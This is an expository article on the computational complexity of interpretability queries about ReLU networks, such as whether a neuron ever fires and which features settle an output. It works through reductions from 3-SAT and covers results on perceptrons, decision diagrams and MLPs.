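# Local and global queries about neural network internals and what they cost to answer

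## What a query about a network asks and how its cost is measured

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula, and training sets the numbers in it, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, read every intermediate value and change any part of it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, therefore have far better access to a network than biologists have to a brain. But even with this access, some questions about a network seem to need more computing than anyone could supply. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, helps distinguish these questions from the easy ones.

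The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It takes three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each 0 or 1. The first layer has two neurons, $a = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $b = \max(0,\, x_3 - x_1)$. The second layer has two more, $c = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ and $d = \max(0,\, a + b)$. The output is 1 if $c + d$ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. We can ask two questions about this network. Why does it output 1 on the input (1, 1, 0)? Does any input make neuron $c$ fire, meaning that its value is above zero?

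Running the network on (1, 1, 0) answers the "why" question. The run gives $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0$, $d = 1$ and output 1, which is a complete record of the computation and shows that neuron $a$ caused the output. The same run shows only that $c$ doesn't fire on this one input, leaving seven others to check. Running all eight shows that $c$ never fires. This can also be proved without running them, because $a$ fires only if $x_1 = 1$, $b$ fires only if $x_1 = 0$, and $c$ needs both conditions at once. Eight inputs are few enough to check individually, but a few hundred features produce far too many, so a shortcut like this becomes necessary.

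A network of this type is called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. The function max(0, x) is called the ReLU, and one run of the network on one input is called a forward pass. A circuit is a subset of the network's components together with the connections among them. For example, neurons $a$ and $d$ form a circuit. With the other neurons set to zero, this circuit still outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0), but on (0, 0, 1), where $b$ carries the signal, it outputs 0 while the full network outputs 1. Whether the circuit "explains" the network therefore depends on which inputs are considered.

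### From a question to a query

To turn "Why?" into a query a computer can answer, someone has to specify what goes in (a network, perhaps an input, perhaps a set of neurons) and what has to come out. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of judging interpretability by how much computation such queries take. Its example is a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers, and an author who demands a reason. The editor could answer different queries about the same rejection by naming the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, naming a few features of the paper that forced the rejection whatever the rest contained, or reporting how rarely papers with a certain feature are accepted.

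Most queries are stated as yes-or-no problems. For example, "find the smallest change that flips the output" becomes "is there a change of at most $k$ features that flips the output?" A proof that the yes-or-no version is hard also shows that finding the smallest change is hard, since anyone who could find the smallest change could immediately answer the yes-or-no version.

Barceló and colleagues tested the folklore claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. They count one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given query, if answering the query for it falls in a strictly lower complexity class. By this measure, MLPs were mostly the least interpretable, as the folklore suggests. But the ranking of two simpler classes, single-layer perceptrons and a generalisation of decision trees, changes with the query. How hard a query is to answer therefore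 depends on both the query and the model class, and there may be no such thing as a model's interpretability in general. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not claim that their measure captures what a person means by understanding.

All their queries concern a given input, though they remark that the framework would extend to queries about the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) made this extension in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, pairing each local query with a global version that takes no particular input and requires the same condition to hold for every input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, then applied the approach to the neurons inside the network instead of the input features.

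### One input, a list, a region, every input

Researchers use the word "local" for different scopes. Bassan and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it matches the network on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it does so on all possible inputs. Both uses of "local" are reasonable, because checking 500 inputs takes 500 times as much computation as checking one, and whoever asks the query has to write down the list of inputs anyway.

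*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model that approximates the network well on a closed ball, meaning all inputs within some distance $r$ of a chosen one. If the features are real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be listed. A statement about the ball has the same logical form as a global statement ("for all inputs such that ...") but covers a smaller domain, so "regional" is a better name for it. The same paper calls an explanation global if it holds on a "task-relevant region", which may also exclude some possible inputs.

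The distinction matters in practice for circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a circuit can agree with its network on every tested input and disagree on inputs close by. They therefore ask for agreement, up to a tolerance, everywhere in the balls around the tested inputs. Software called a verifier settles such questions. It takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of a forbidden output, and determines whether any input that meets the condition produces the forbidden output. The query is regional if the condition confines the inputs to a ball, and global if there is no condition.

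Even when every feature is 0 or 1, the number of inputs in a region grows quickly as more features are allowed to differ. For an input with 30 features, 174,437 inputs differ from it in at most 5 features, counting the input itself. More than 600 million differ in at most 15.

### Where the cost comes in

A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Complexity theorists treat a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. These problems make up the class P, which includes running a network on one input or on each input in a list. The difficulty arises when a query uses "there is" or "for all", which logicians call quantifiers, to range over more things than anyone could list.

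| Class | Form of the question | Example about a network |
|---|---|---|
| P | no quantifier beyond a given list | Does this neuron fire on this input? |
| NP | there is ... | Can changing at most $k$ features of this input flip the output? |
| coNP | for all ... | Do these features of this input settle the output, whatever the others are? |
| $\Sigma_2^p$ | there is ... such that for all ... | Is there a set of at most $k$ features of this input that settles the output? |
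| $\Pi_2^p$ | for all ... there is ... | Whatever the input, can changing these features alone flip the output? |
| #P | how many ... | With these features fixed, how many settings of the others give output 1? |

A "yes" answer to an NP question has a witness that anyone can check quickly, though finding it may be laborious. For the question about changing $k$ features, the witness is the changed input, which we can check by counting the features that differ from the original and comparing the network's outputs on the two inputs. For a coNP question, a "no" answer is quick to check because a single counterexample proves it. #P contains the counting versions of NP questions, where the answer is the number of witnesses.

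Only the $\Pi_2^p$ example starts from every input. The other examples start from a single input, or part of one, but still fall into five different classes, because the condition "whatever the others are" covers a vast number of inputs. A query can be local in what it explains and still quantify over inputs, which makes some local queries intractable.

Two quantifiers of the same sort in a row cost no more, as far as the class goes, than one. Bassan and colleagues supply a clean case. A set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason for the output $f(x)$ if, with those features held at their values in $x$, the output stays the same however one fills in the rest:

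$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Here $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. In the small network above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a sufficient reason for the output on (1, 1, 0), because $x_3$ has no influence once $x_1 = 1$. The global version requires the same of every input $x$:

$$\forall x\, \forall z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

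The local and global queries are both in coNP for MLPs, even though the global one seems to demand much more. Its two "for alls" merge into one, so a counterexample is a pair $(x, z)$, which is twice as long as one for the local query but still quick to check with two forward passes. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the small network, one counterexample is $x$ = (0, 0, 1) with a $z$ that switches $x_3$ off, which drops the output from 1 to 0.

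"There is" and "for all" quantifiers can't be merged when they alternate. Suppose someone claims that a set of at most $k$ features settles the output, and produces the set. The claim can't be checked quickly, because checking it means answering a "for all" question, which is as hard as a coNP problem. This puts the query one level higher, in $\Sigma_2^p$. Bassan and colleagues describe this class as the problems one could solve in NP with free access to a solver for coNP problems; $\Pi_2^p$ is defined the same way with NP and coNP exchanged. Local and global queries differ by the same one level in the search for small circuits. The local query, "there is a circuit that matches the network on this input", has one quantifier, while the global query, "there is a circuit that matches it on all inputs", has two that alternate.

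Quantifiers in these queries range over inputs, sets of features or sets of neurons, and each of these collections grows exponentially with the number of features or neurons. A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ subsets, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A search through circuits can therefore be infeasible even if the query fixes a single input and each check takes only one forward pass.

Counting a query's quantifiers gives an upper bound on its complexity, but the actual complexity can be lower. Adolfi and colleagues consider the search for at least $k$ neurons that each reach some threshold on every input in one list and stay below it on every input in another. There are exponentially many sets of neurons, but each neuron can be checked separately, so it is enough to run the network on both lists and count the neurons that pass. Global queries can also be easier than their local versions.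 *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports global explanations of input features that are efficient to compute where the local ones remain hard.

### What a hardness result claims

A separate proof must show that a query needs as much computation as the upper bound allows. This proof is usually a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the query. A query is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

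Such a result is conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP. If the two were equal, $\Sigma_2^p$ and $\Pi_2^p$ would also equal P. Almost all theorists expect that P and NP differ, that the levels above NP are strictly harder than NP, and that #P is harder still.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers an NP-hard query correctly for every network. The query may still be easy for particular networks, as it is for the one with eight inputs, and whether trained networks resemble the worst cases is an empirical question. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, arguing that too little is known about real interpretability problems to justify assuming they are easier. Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus among the limitations of their work and would like an analysis based on whatever parameters make a model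 hard to interpret in practice.

Barceló and colleagues took a step in that direction with parameterized complexity, the study of whether the exponential growth in running time can be confined to one small number. In the vertex cover problem, for example, the task is to choose at most $k$ points of a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. The problem is NP-complete, but an algorithm solves it in time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the graph, which is manageable for small $k$ even when the graph is large. The ordinary complexity classes could not separate shallow MLPs from deep ones, because the hardness proofs already work with a few layers. Using the finer parameterized classes, and under assumptions specific to those classes, Barceló and colleagues showed that the query about changing $k$ features is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of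 36, as long as the weights do not have too many digits.

A query's exact complexity class affects how it can be answered in practice. An NP-complete query can be translated efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers have spent decades improving satisfiability solvers, which do well on many large instances. Adolfi and colleagues consider these solvers a practical way to answer some circuit queries about single inputs. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete query has no efficient translation into satisfiability unless NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are equal.

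### Why full access to the weights does not remove the cost

The number of possible inputs doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Thirty features give 1,073,741,824 inputs, which a machine running a million forward passes a second can process in about 18 minutes. With sixty features, the same machine would need about 36,000 years. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. Having the network's weights makes it possible to run any of these inputs, but doesn't reduce the number of inputs.

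That alone proves little, since trying everything is rarely the best method. In the small network, the weights gave a shortcut, because $a$ and $b$ pull in opposite directions on $x_1$, and this settled the matter for all eight inputs at once. Even a clever reading of the weights may not always give such a shortcut. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), an earlier paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, proves that even basic circuit-finding queries are infeasible, and that settling for approximate answers does not make them feasible. The paper examines the belief, which it attributes to many researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI, that full observability makes artificial networks a shortcut to understanding.

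The reason is that a network's weights can encode any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn a formula into an equivalent ReLU network in polynomial time. A neuron that outputs max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT. A neuron that adds up $n$ inputs and subtracts $n - 1$ before the ReLU computes AND, as neuron $a$ in the small network does for two inputs. OR can be built from NOT and AND. Reading the weights of such a network amounts to reading the formula, and nobody knows a fast way to tell, for every formula, whether some assignment makes it true.

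## Whether a given neuron ever fires

A researcher who suspects that a neuron triggers unwanted behaviour can check whether it fires on a given input with one forward pass, stopping at the neuron's layer. The global query is whether any input raises the neuron's value above zero. Complexity theorists call this reachability. They usually put the condition on the network's output instead of on a hidden neuron, but this makes little difference because deleting every later layer turns the hidden neuron into an output.

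### The first hidden layer is an exception

A neuron in the first hidden layer reads the features directly, and for such a neuron the global query is as cheap as the local one. Say that each feature $x_i$ can take any value from $l_i$ to $u_i$, so that the possible inputs form a box. The neuron computes $\max(0,\, w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. Because the features vary independently, the weighted sum is largest when each of them sits at whichever bound raises it:

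$$b + \sum_i \max(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i).$$

The neuron fires somewhere in the box exactly when this number is positive. In the small network with three features, neuron $a = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ reaches 1 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and neuron $b = \max(0,\, x_3 - x_1)$ reaches 1 when $x_3 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$. The formula also works for features that can only be 0 or 1, because the input that maximizes the neuron's value is a corner of the box.

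If linear inequalities tie the features together, such as a cap on their sum, the formula no longer applies. The task becomes a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, and algorithms can still solve it in polynomial time. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces reachability to a linear program for any network whose neurons only take weighted sums, with no ReLU. A first-layer neuron's own ReLU adds no difficulty, because the neuron fires exactly when its weighted sum is positive. But if the features must obey linear inequalities and also be 0 or 1, the task is integer programming, which is NP-hard.

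One layer further in, the formula no longer gives exact answers. Neuron $c = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ never fires, whether the features are limited to zeros and ones or can take any value in between, because $a$ is at most $x_1$ and $b$ is at most $1 - x_1$, so $a + b$ never exceeds 1. But $a$ and $b$ each range from 0 to 1, so treating them as independent features gives $c$ a maximum of 1. Both ranges are correct, but no input makes $a$ and $b$ equal 1 together. Treating the neurons of the previous layer as independent can therefore sometimes prove that a neuron never fires, but it can't prove that a neuron does fire.

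### Encoding a formula in two layers

The dependence between first-layer neurons is enough to encode 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF formula is satisfiable. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins up to three literals by OR, and a literal is a variable or its negation.

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, in which no clause mentions the same variable twice. The network has one feature $x_i$ per variable, free to take any value from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value $x_i$ if it is the variable itself and $1 - x_i$ if it is the negation. The first layer contains one neuron for each clause:

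$$r_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the literal values in clause } j).$$

On an input of zeros and ones, $r_j$ is 0 if clause $j$ is true and 1 if it is false, so the sum of the $r_j$ counts the broken clauses. The trouble is that features can also take values in between. Setting every feature to 0.5 gives any clause with two or three literals a sum of at least 1, so none of these clauses counts as broken, even if the formula is contradictory. A second set of terms penalises such inputs:

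$$g_i = x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1).$$

This equals $x_i$ up to 0.5 and $1 - x_i$ from there on, which is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The target neuron is in the second layer:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_j r_j - \sum_i g_i\Big).$$

The plain $x_i$ in $g_i$ is never negative, so it can pass through a first-layer neuron unchanged. The target neuron therefore takes input from $m + 2n$ first-layer neurons, and writing down the network takes about as long as writing down the formula.

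Neuron $v$ fires on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding input makes every $r_j$ and every $g_i$ zero, so $v = 1$. For the other direction, suppose $v$ fires on some input $x$, perhaps one full of fractions. Then the $r_j$ and $g_i$ together add up to less than 1. Round every feature to the nearer of 0 and 1, choosing either for 0.5. This moves feature $i$ by exactly $g_i$. Before the rounding, the literal values in clause $j$ added up to at least $1 - r_j$, so afterwards they add up to at least

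$$1 - r_j - \sum_{i \text{ in clause } j} g_i \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_j r_j - \sum_i g_i \;>\; 0.$$

After rounding, the sum is a whole number above 0, so it is at least 1 and clause $j$ is true. The same holds for every clause, so the rounded input satisfies the formula.

For example, only the assignment (1, 1) satisfies all three of the clauses ($x_1$ or $x_2$), (not $x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$). Adding a fourth clause, (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$), leaves no satisfying assignment.

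| Input | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $g_1 + g_2$ | $v$, three clauses | $r_4$ | $v$, four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With three clauses, $v$ fires at (1, 1) and on nearby inputs such as (0.9, 0.9). With four clauses, no input in the box activates it. This follows from the rounding argument, because none of the four corners activates $v$. The table alone doesn't prove it, since it covers only six of infinitely many inputs.

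### Evidence that a neuron fires and evidence that it is silent

A fast procedure for the firing query would solve 3-SAT fast, so the query is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because an input that fires the neuron is a short certificate. Deciding whether some input fires the neuron is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether no input does is coNP-complete. Firing inputs may be so rare that random sampling would almost certainly miss them. Some silent neurons, such as $c$, have short proofs of silence, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every network. If one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

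Proving membership in NP takes care because the features are real numbers, and the only inputs that fire a neuron might have too many digits to write down in reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, solved this problem by using a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU's weighted sum is above or below zero. Once these states are fixed, every neuron's value is a linear function of the features, and the states themselves are linear inequalities. A linear program then determines whether some input produces these states and meets the condition on the output. Standard results about linear programs also guarantee that if any input fires the neuron, one with a manageable number of digits does too.

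In their proof, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ combinations of ReLU states, and checking each combination takes one linear program. Reachability is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the number of features.

Sälzer and Lange were repairing an earlier proof. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the conditions on the inputs and on the outputs are both lists of linear inequalities. Their network computes $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - \text{sum of literal values})$ for each clause, adds up the results and requires the total to reach the number of clauses. To keep the inputs near 0 or 1, it also computes

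$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

for every feature, with a very small $\varepsilon$, and requires the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$.

Sälzer and Lange point out that every $x$ from 0 to 1 passes this last check. At $x = 0.5$, for instance, both terms are zero. The input (0.5, 0.5) would therefore count as a solution of the contradictory four-clause formula, because each clause has a literal sum of exactly 1. Their replacement, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, is zero only at 0 and 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, it equals $-g_i$. They add that there was never reason to doubt the theorem itself. A later version of *Reluplex* corrected the check on the inputs but still lacked the argument about the number of digits.

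### How little a network needs for the query to be hard

The networks in these proofs look nothing like trained ones, so the hardness may depend on some odd feature of them. Much of the later work removes such features one at a time.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the first version of their paper, Sälzer and Lange showed that a single hidden layer is enough. The expanded version gives a network with one output, $2n + m$ hidden ReLUs and conditions that each restrict only one feature or the output. The features must lie between 0 and 1, and the output $y$ must equal $n/2$, its largest possible value. The clause neurons are the $r_j$ from above, and $y = n/2 - \sum_j r_j - \sum_i g_i$ on the box. The target neuron is $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + y - n/2)$, which fires whenever $y$ comes within 1 of its maximum. The rounding argument shows that this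 leeway allows no false solutions. The largest value $v$ can reach is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't, so the difficulty doesn't come from distinguishing two nearly equal numbers.

Sälzer and Lange also show that reachability remains NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the two numbers, including 1 and −1. The proof uses eight layers, counting the input and output layers. The query also stays hard if every neuron is a ReLU with inputs from at most two neurons in the previous layer.

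The problem also remains hard without biases or bounds on the features. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden ReLU layer, one output and no biases ever has a positive output, when its features can be any real numbers. A second-layer neuron fires exactly when its weighted sum is positive, so this is the same problem as deciding whether such a neuron ever fires.

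Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. The question is whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight, which is NP-complete to decide. The network has one feature per node and computes

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

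If the features are 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the others, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. If no such split has a positive total, no input makes the output positive. This is because any input places the nodes on a line according to their feature values, and each gap between neighbouring values splits them into a left and a right group. $\varphi(x)$ is the sum of the totals for these splits, each multiplied by the width of its gap, so it can be positive only if at least one total is positive. For a triangle with edge weights 2, −3 and −1, splitting off the node where the edges of weight 2 and −1 meet gives a total of 1, so the output can be positive. If the −1 becomes −2, the three possible splits total 0, −1 and −5, and no input makes the output positive.

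### Restricting the inputs to a small region

In a network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. So if an input gives a positive output, it still does after being scaled down towards zero by any amount. Adding biases can centre this pattern on any other point instead. Froese and colleagues use this to prove that it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays below a given threshold throughout a region, for any threshold and any region that contains some small ball. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

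In the worst case, a regional query about a tiny ball around one input is as hard as the query about all inputs. This case is rather special because the switching points of all the hidden ReLUs lie at the centre of the ball. In a less contrived network, most ReLUs may stay on or stay off throughout a small ball, where they behave like linear functions. Only the ReLUs that can change state require a choice between on and off, so the limit in Sälzer and Lange's polynomial-time result for a limited number of ReLUs applies only to them. Katz and colleagues mention earlier methods that considered only regions where no ReLU changes state. The query is easy in such a region, but the region may be much smaller than the one the researcher cares about.

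### Few features and few layers

The formula construction uses one feature per variable, which leaves open whether the question is easy to answer for networks with few features. Such networks can be checked one region of the input space at a time. In a network with two features, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 100 such lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Within each region, a second-layer neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the features, so solving one linear program determines whether the neuron fires there. With ten features, 100 first-layer neurons can produce about 19 trillion regions, and the method can require a linear program for each.

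Each further layer can subdivide every region again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that for a neuron in layer $\ell$ of a network with $d$ features and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, this method takes about

$$n^{(\ell - 1)d}$$

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the network's description. For a fixed number of features and layers this is polynomial time, and for $\ell = 1$ the exponent is zero, which is the first-layer exception again.

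Froese and colleagues show that it is very unlikely that any algorithm can confine the exponential growth to $d$ in the way that the vertex cover algorithm confines it to the factor $2^k$. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow roughly in proportion to $d$ for a neuron in the second layer or any fixed later one, even with all biases zero. The hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. They also prove that the query is W[$\ell - 1$]-hard with respect to $d$. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems for which theorists expect no algorithm of the vertex cover kind. Each class includes the one before, so by this measure the query is harder for deeper neurons.

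The proof for the second layer shows how a few features can encode a large search. It starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour in a graph with $k$ colours, so that all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. The network has one feature per colour. Each node has a whole number as its code, and setting a feature to a node's code selects that node. The codes come from a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, so a sum of 6 can only come from the nodes with codes 2 and 4.

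The hidden neurons form narrow spikes. One group of spikes adds 1 to the output for each feature that equals a node's code, and another adds 1 for each pair of features whose sum matches an edge. For three colours, the output can reach 6 if the graph has the required triple and otherwise never exceeds 5. A second-layer neuron that subtracts 5 from this output therefore fires on some input exactly when the graph has the triple. The number of neurons grows with the number of nodes and edges, but the number of features stays at three.

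Froese and colleagues prove that the firing query is NP-hard even for networks with a single real-valued input feature, if depth is unlimited. In the proof, the input is a long number whose digits stand for choices. The first layers read off the digits one after another, and later layers check a logical formula on them. With one feature and a fixed number of layers, the region method still takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of layers, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis again rules out a substantial improvement.

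The difficulty persists when the layers are narrow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether some input satisfies a given condition on the output is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. With one neuron per layer, the query takes polynomial time because the network's output is monotonic in its input and its graph has a manageable number of straight pieces. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness for deep networks of width four whose permitted inputs and target outputs each form a convex set in the four-dimensional unit cube.

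### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Estimating how strongly a neuron can fire is also hard. Froese and colleagues show that, even with one hidden layer, it is hard to approximate a network's largest output within any constant factor, because such an estimate would still distinguish a positive maximum from a maximum of zero.

Froese and colleagues note that a slightly different query about the same second-layer neuron, whether its weighted sum is zero on every input, can be decided in polynomial time. The sum can only bend where a first-layer neuron switches on or off, so it is enough to check that the bends cancel and that the linear function and constant that remain are both zero. But a neuron that never fires can have a weighted sum that varies a great deal, as long as it never becomes positive, and it is hard to rule out a positive value.

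*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that verification can remain hard even after small random changes to a network's weights. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for these perturbed networks unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which theorists consider unlikely. The result concerns networks designed to be hard before the noise was added, so it doesn't settle how trained networks behave. Katz and colleagues have some evidence on trained networks, from 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their verifier proved several properties of these networks and could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, which left far fewer than the theoretical $2^{300}$ combinations to examine.

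## Which input features settle the output

The small network with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. On the input (1, 1, 1), two pairs of features are sufficient reasons for the output. Holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 forces the output to be 1 whatever $x_3$ is, and holding $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1 forces it to be 1 whatever $x_1$ is. No pair settles the output on every input, so the only globally sufficient set contains all three features.

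Bassan and colleagues study four queries of this kind, each in a local and a global version, for features that are 0 or 1. The simplest is whether a given set of features is sufficient. The next is whether there is a sufficient set of at most $k$ features. Small explanations are usually more useful, so researchers look for a minimum sufficient reason, which has the fewest features possible. A weaker goal is a minimal sufficient reason, which would not be sufficient without any one of its features. If a network computes "$x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", both {1} and {2, 3} are minimal reasons for its output on (1, 1, 1), but only {1} is a minimum one.

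The other two queries concern a single feature. A feature is necessary for an input if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason does. In the switch network on (1, 1, 1), $x_2$ is necessary, while $x_1$ and $x_3$ are neither necessary nor redundant. A feature is globally necessary or globally redundant if it is so for every input. Bassan and colleagues connect these queries with tests for bias. For example, a lender may have to show that its model never uses an applicant's gender, which means showing that this feature is globally redundant. (Other features could still act as stand-ins for it.)

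*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the term "global sufficient reason" in a second sense, for a condition that guarantees one particular class, such as "$x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$" for output 1 in the switch network. The sets that Bassan and colleagues study specify features but not their values, and they must determine the output, whichever class it is.

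The results cover perceptrons, decision trees and decision diagrams. A perceptron has no hidden layer and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may merge. In the diagrams considered here, no path tests the same feature twice. Several of the local results come from earlier work, including that of Barceló and colleagues.

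| Query | Diagrams, local | Diagrams, global | Perceptrons, local | Perceptrons, global | MLPs, local | MLPs, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is some set of at most $k$ features sufficient? | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | $\Pi_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |
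| Is this feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |

For MLPs, asking about all inputs instead of one makes necessity harder to check, but it makes redundancy easier to check and a small set of features easier to find.

### Flipping one feature

A feature is necessary for an input if every sufficient reason includes it. There may be a huge number of sufficient reasons, but we don't need to list them, because a feature is necessary exactly when flipping it alone changes the output. If the flip changes the output, fixing all the other features doesn't settle the output, so every sufficient reason must include this one. Otherwise, the other features together form a sufficient reason without it. The local query therefore takes only two forward passes for any network.

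A feature is globally necessary if flipping it changes the output on every input. A single input where the output stays the same is a counterexample, so the query is in coNP. To prove that it is also coNP-hard, Bassan and colleagues take any logical formula $\psi$, add a new variable $y$ and build a network that computes "$\psi$ and $y$". If $\psi$ is true under every assignment, the network's output always equals $y$, so flipping $y$ always changes it. If some assignment makes $\psi$ false, the output under that assignment is 0 for both values of $y$. So $y$ is globally necessary exactly when $\psi$ is true under every assignment, and deciding whether a formula has that property is coNP-complete.

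The same network also shows why global redundancy is hard to check for MLPs. Flipping $y$ changes the output for some input exactly when some assignment makes $\psi$ true. A fast test for global redundancy would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

Few networks have a globally necessary feature. For a feature to be globally necessary, the output must always equal either the feature or its opposite, with the other features determining which. This holds for every feature in a parity check, which outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1. Most features a person would call important are not globally necessary, including all three features of the switch network.

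### Perceptrons and the gaps between sums

For a perceptron, the local check is as easy as the firing query for a first-layer neuron. A set of features is sufficient if, with those features held at their known values, the lowest and highest possible sums fall on the same side of the threshold.

Finding the smallest local set is also easy. The general method is to sort the features by how far releasing each one could move the sum toward the threshold, then release them in increasing order for as long as the margin covers the total. For example, a perceptron with weights 3, 5, 9 and ½ and a threshold of 12¼ has a sum of 17½ on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), which leaves a margin of 5¼. Releasing a feature can lower this sum by at most its weight. Releasing the features with weights ½ and 3 can lower it by up to 3½, which is within the margin, but also releasing the one with weight 5 could lower it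 by 8½. The smallest sufficient reason therefore consists of the features with weights 5 and 9.

The global check breaks down because the features in the set no longer have known values. For example, the first three features of this perceptron, with weights 3, 5 and 9, don't settle the output on every input. The last feature, with weight ½, matters only if the other three add up to exactly 12, because 12 is below the threshold and 12½ is above it. The possible sums of 3, 5 and 9 are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, which include 12. With a threshold of 11¼, the first three features would settle the output, because the last feature would matter only if they added up to 11, which they can't.

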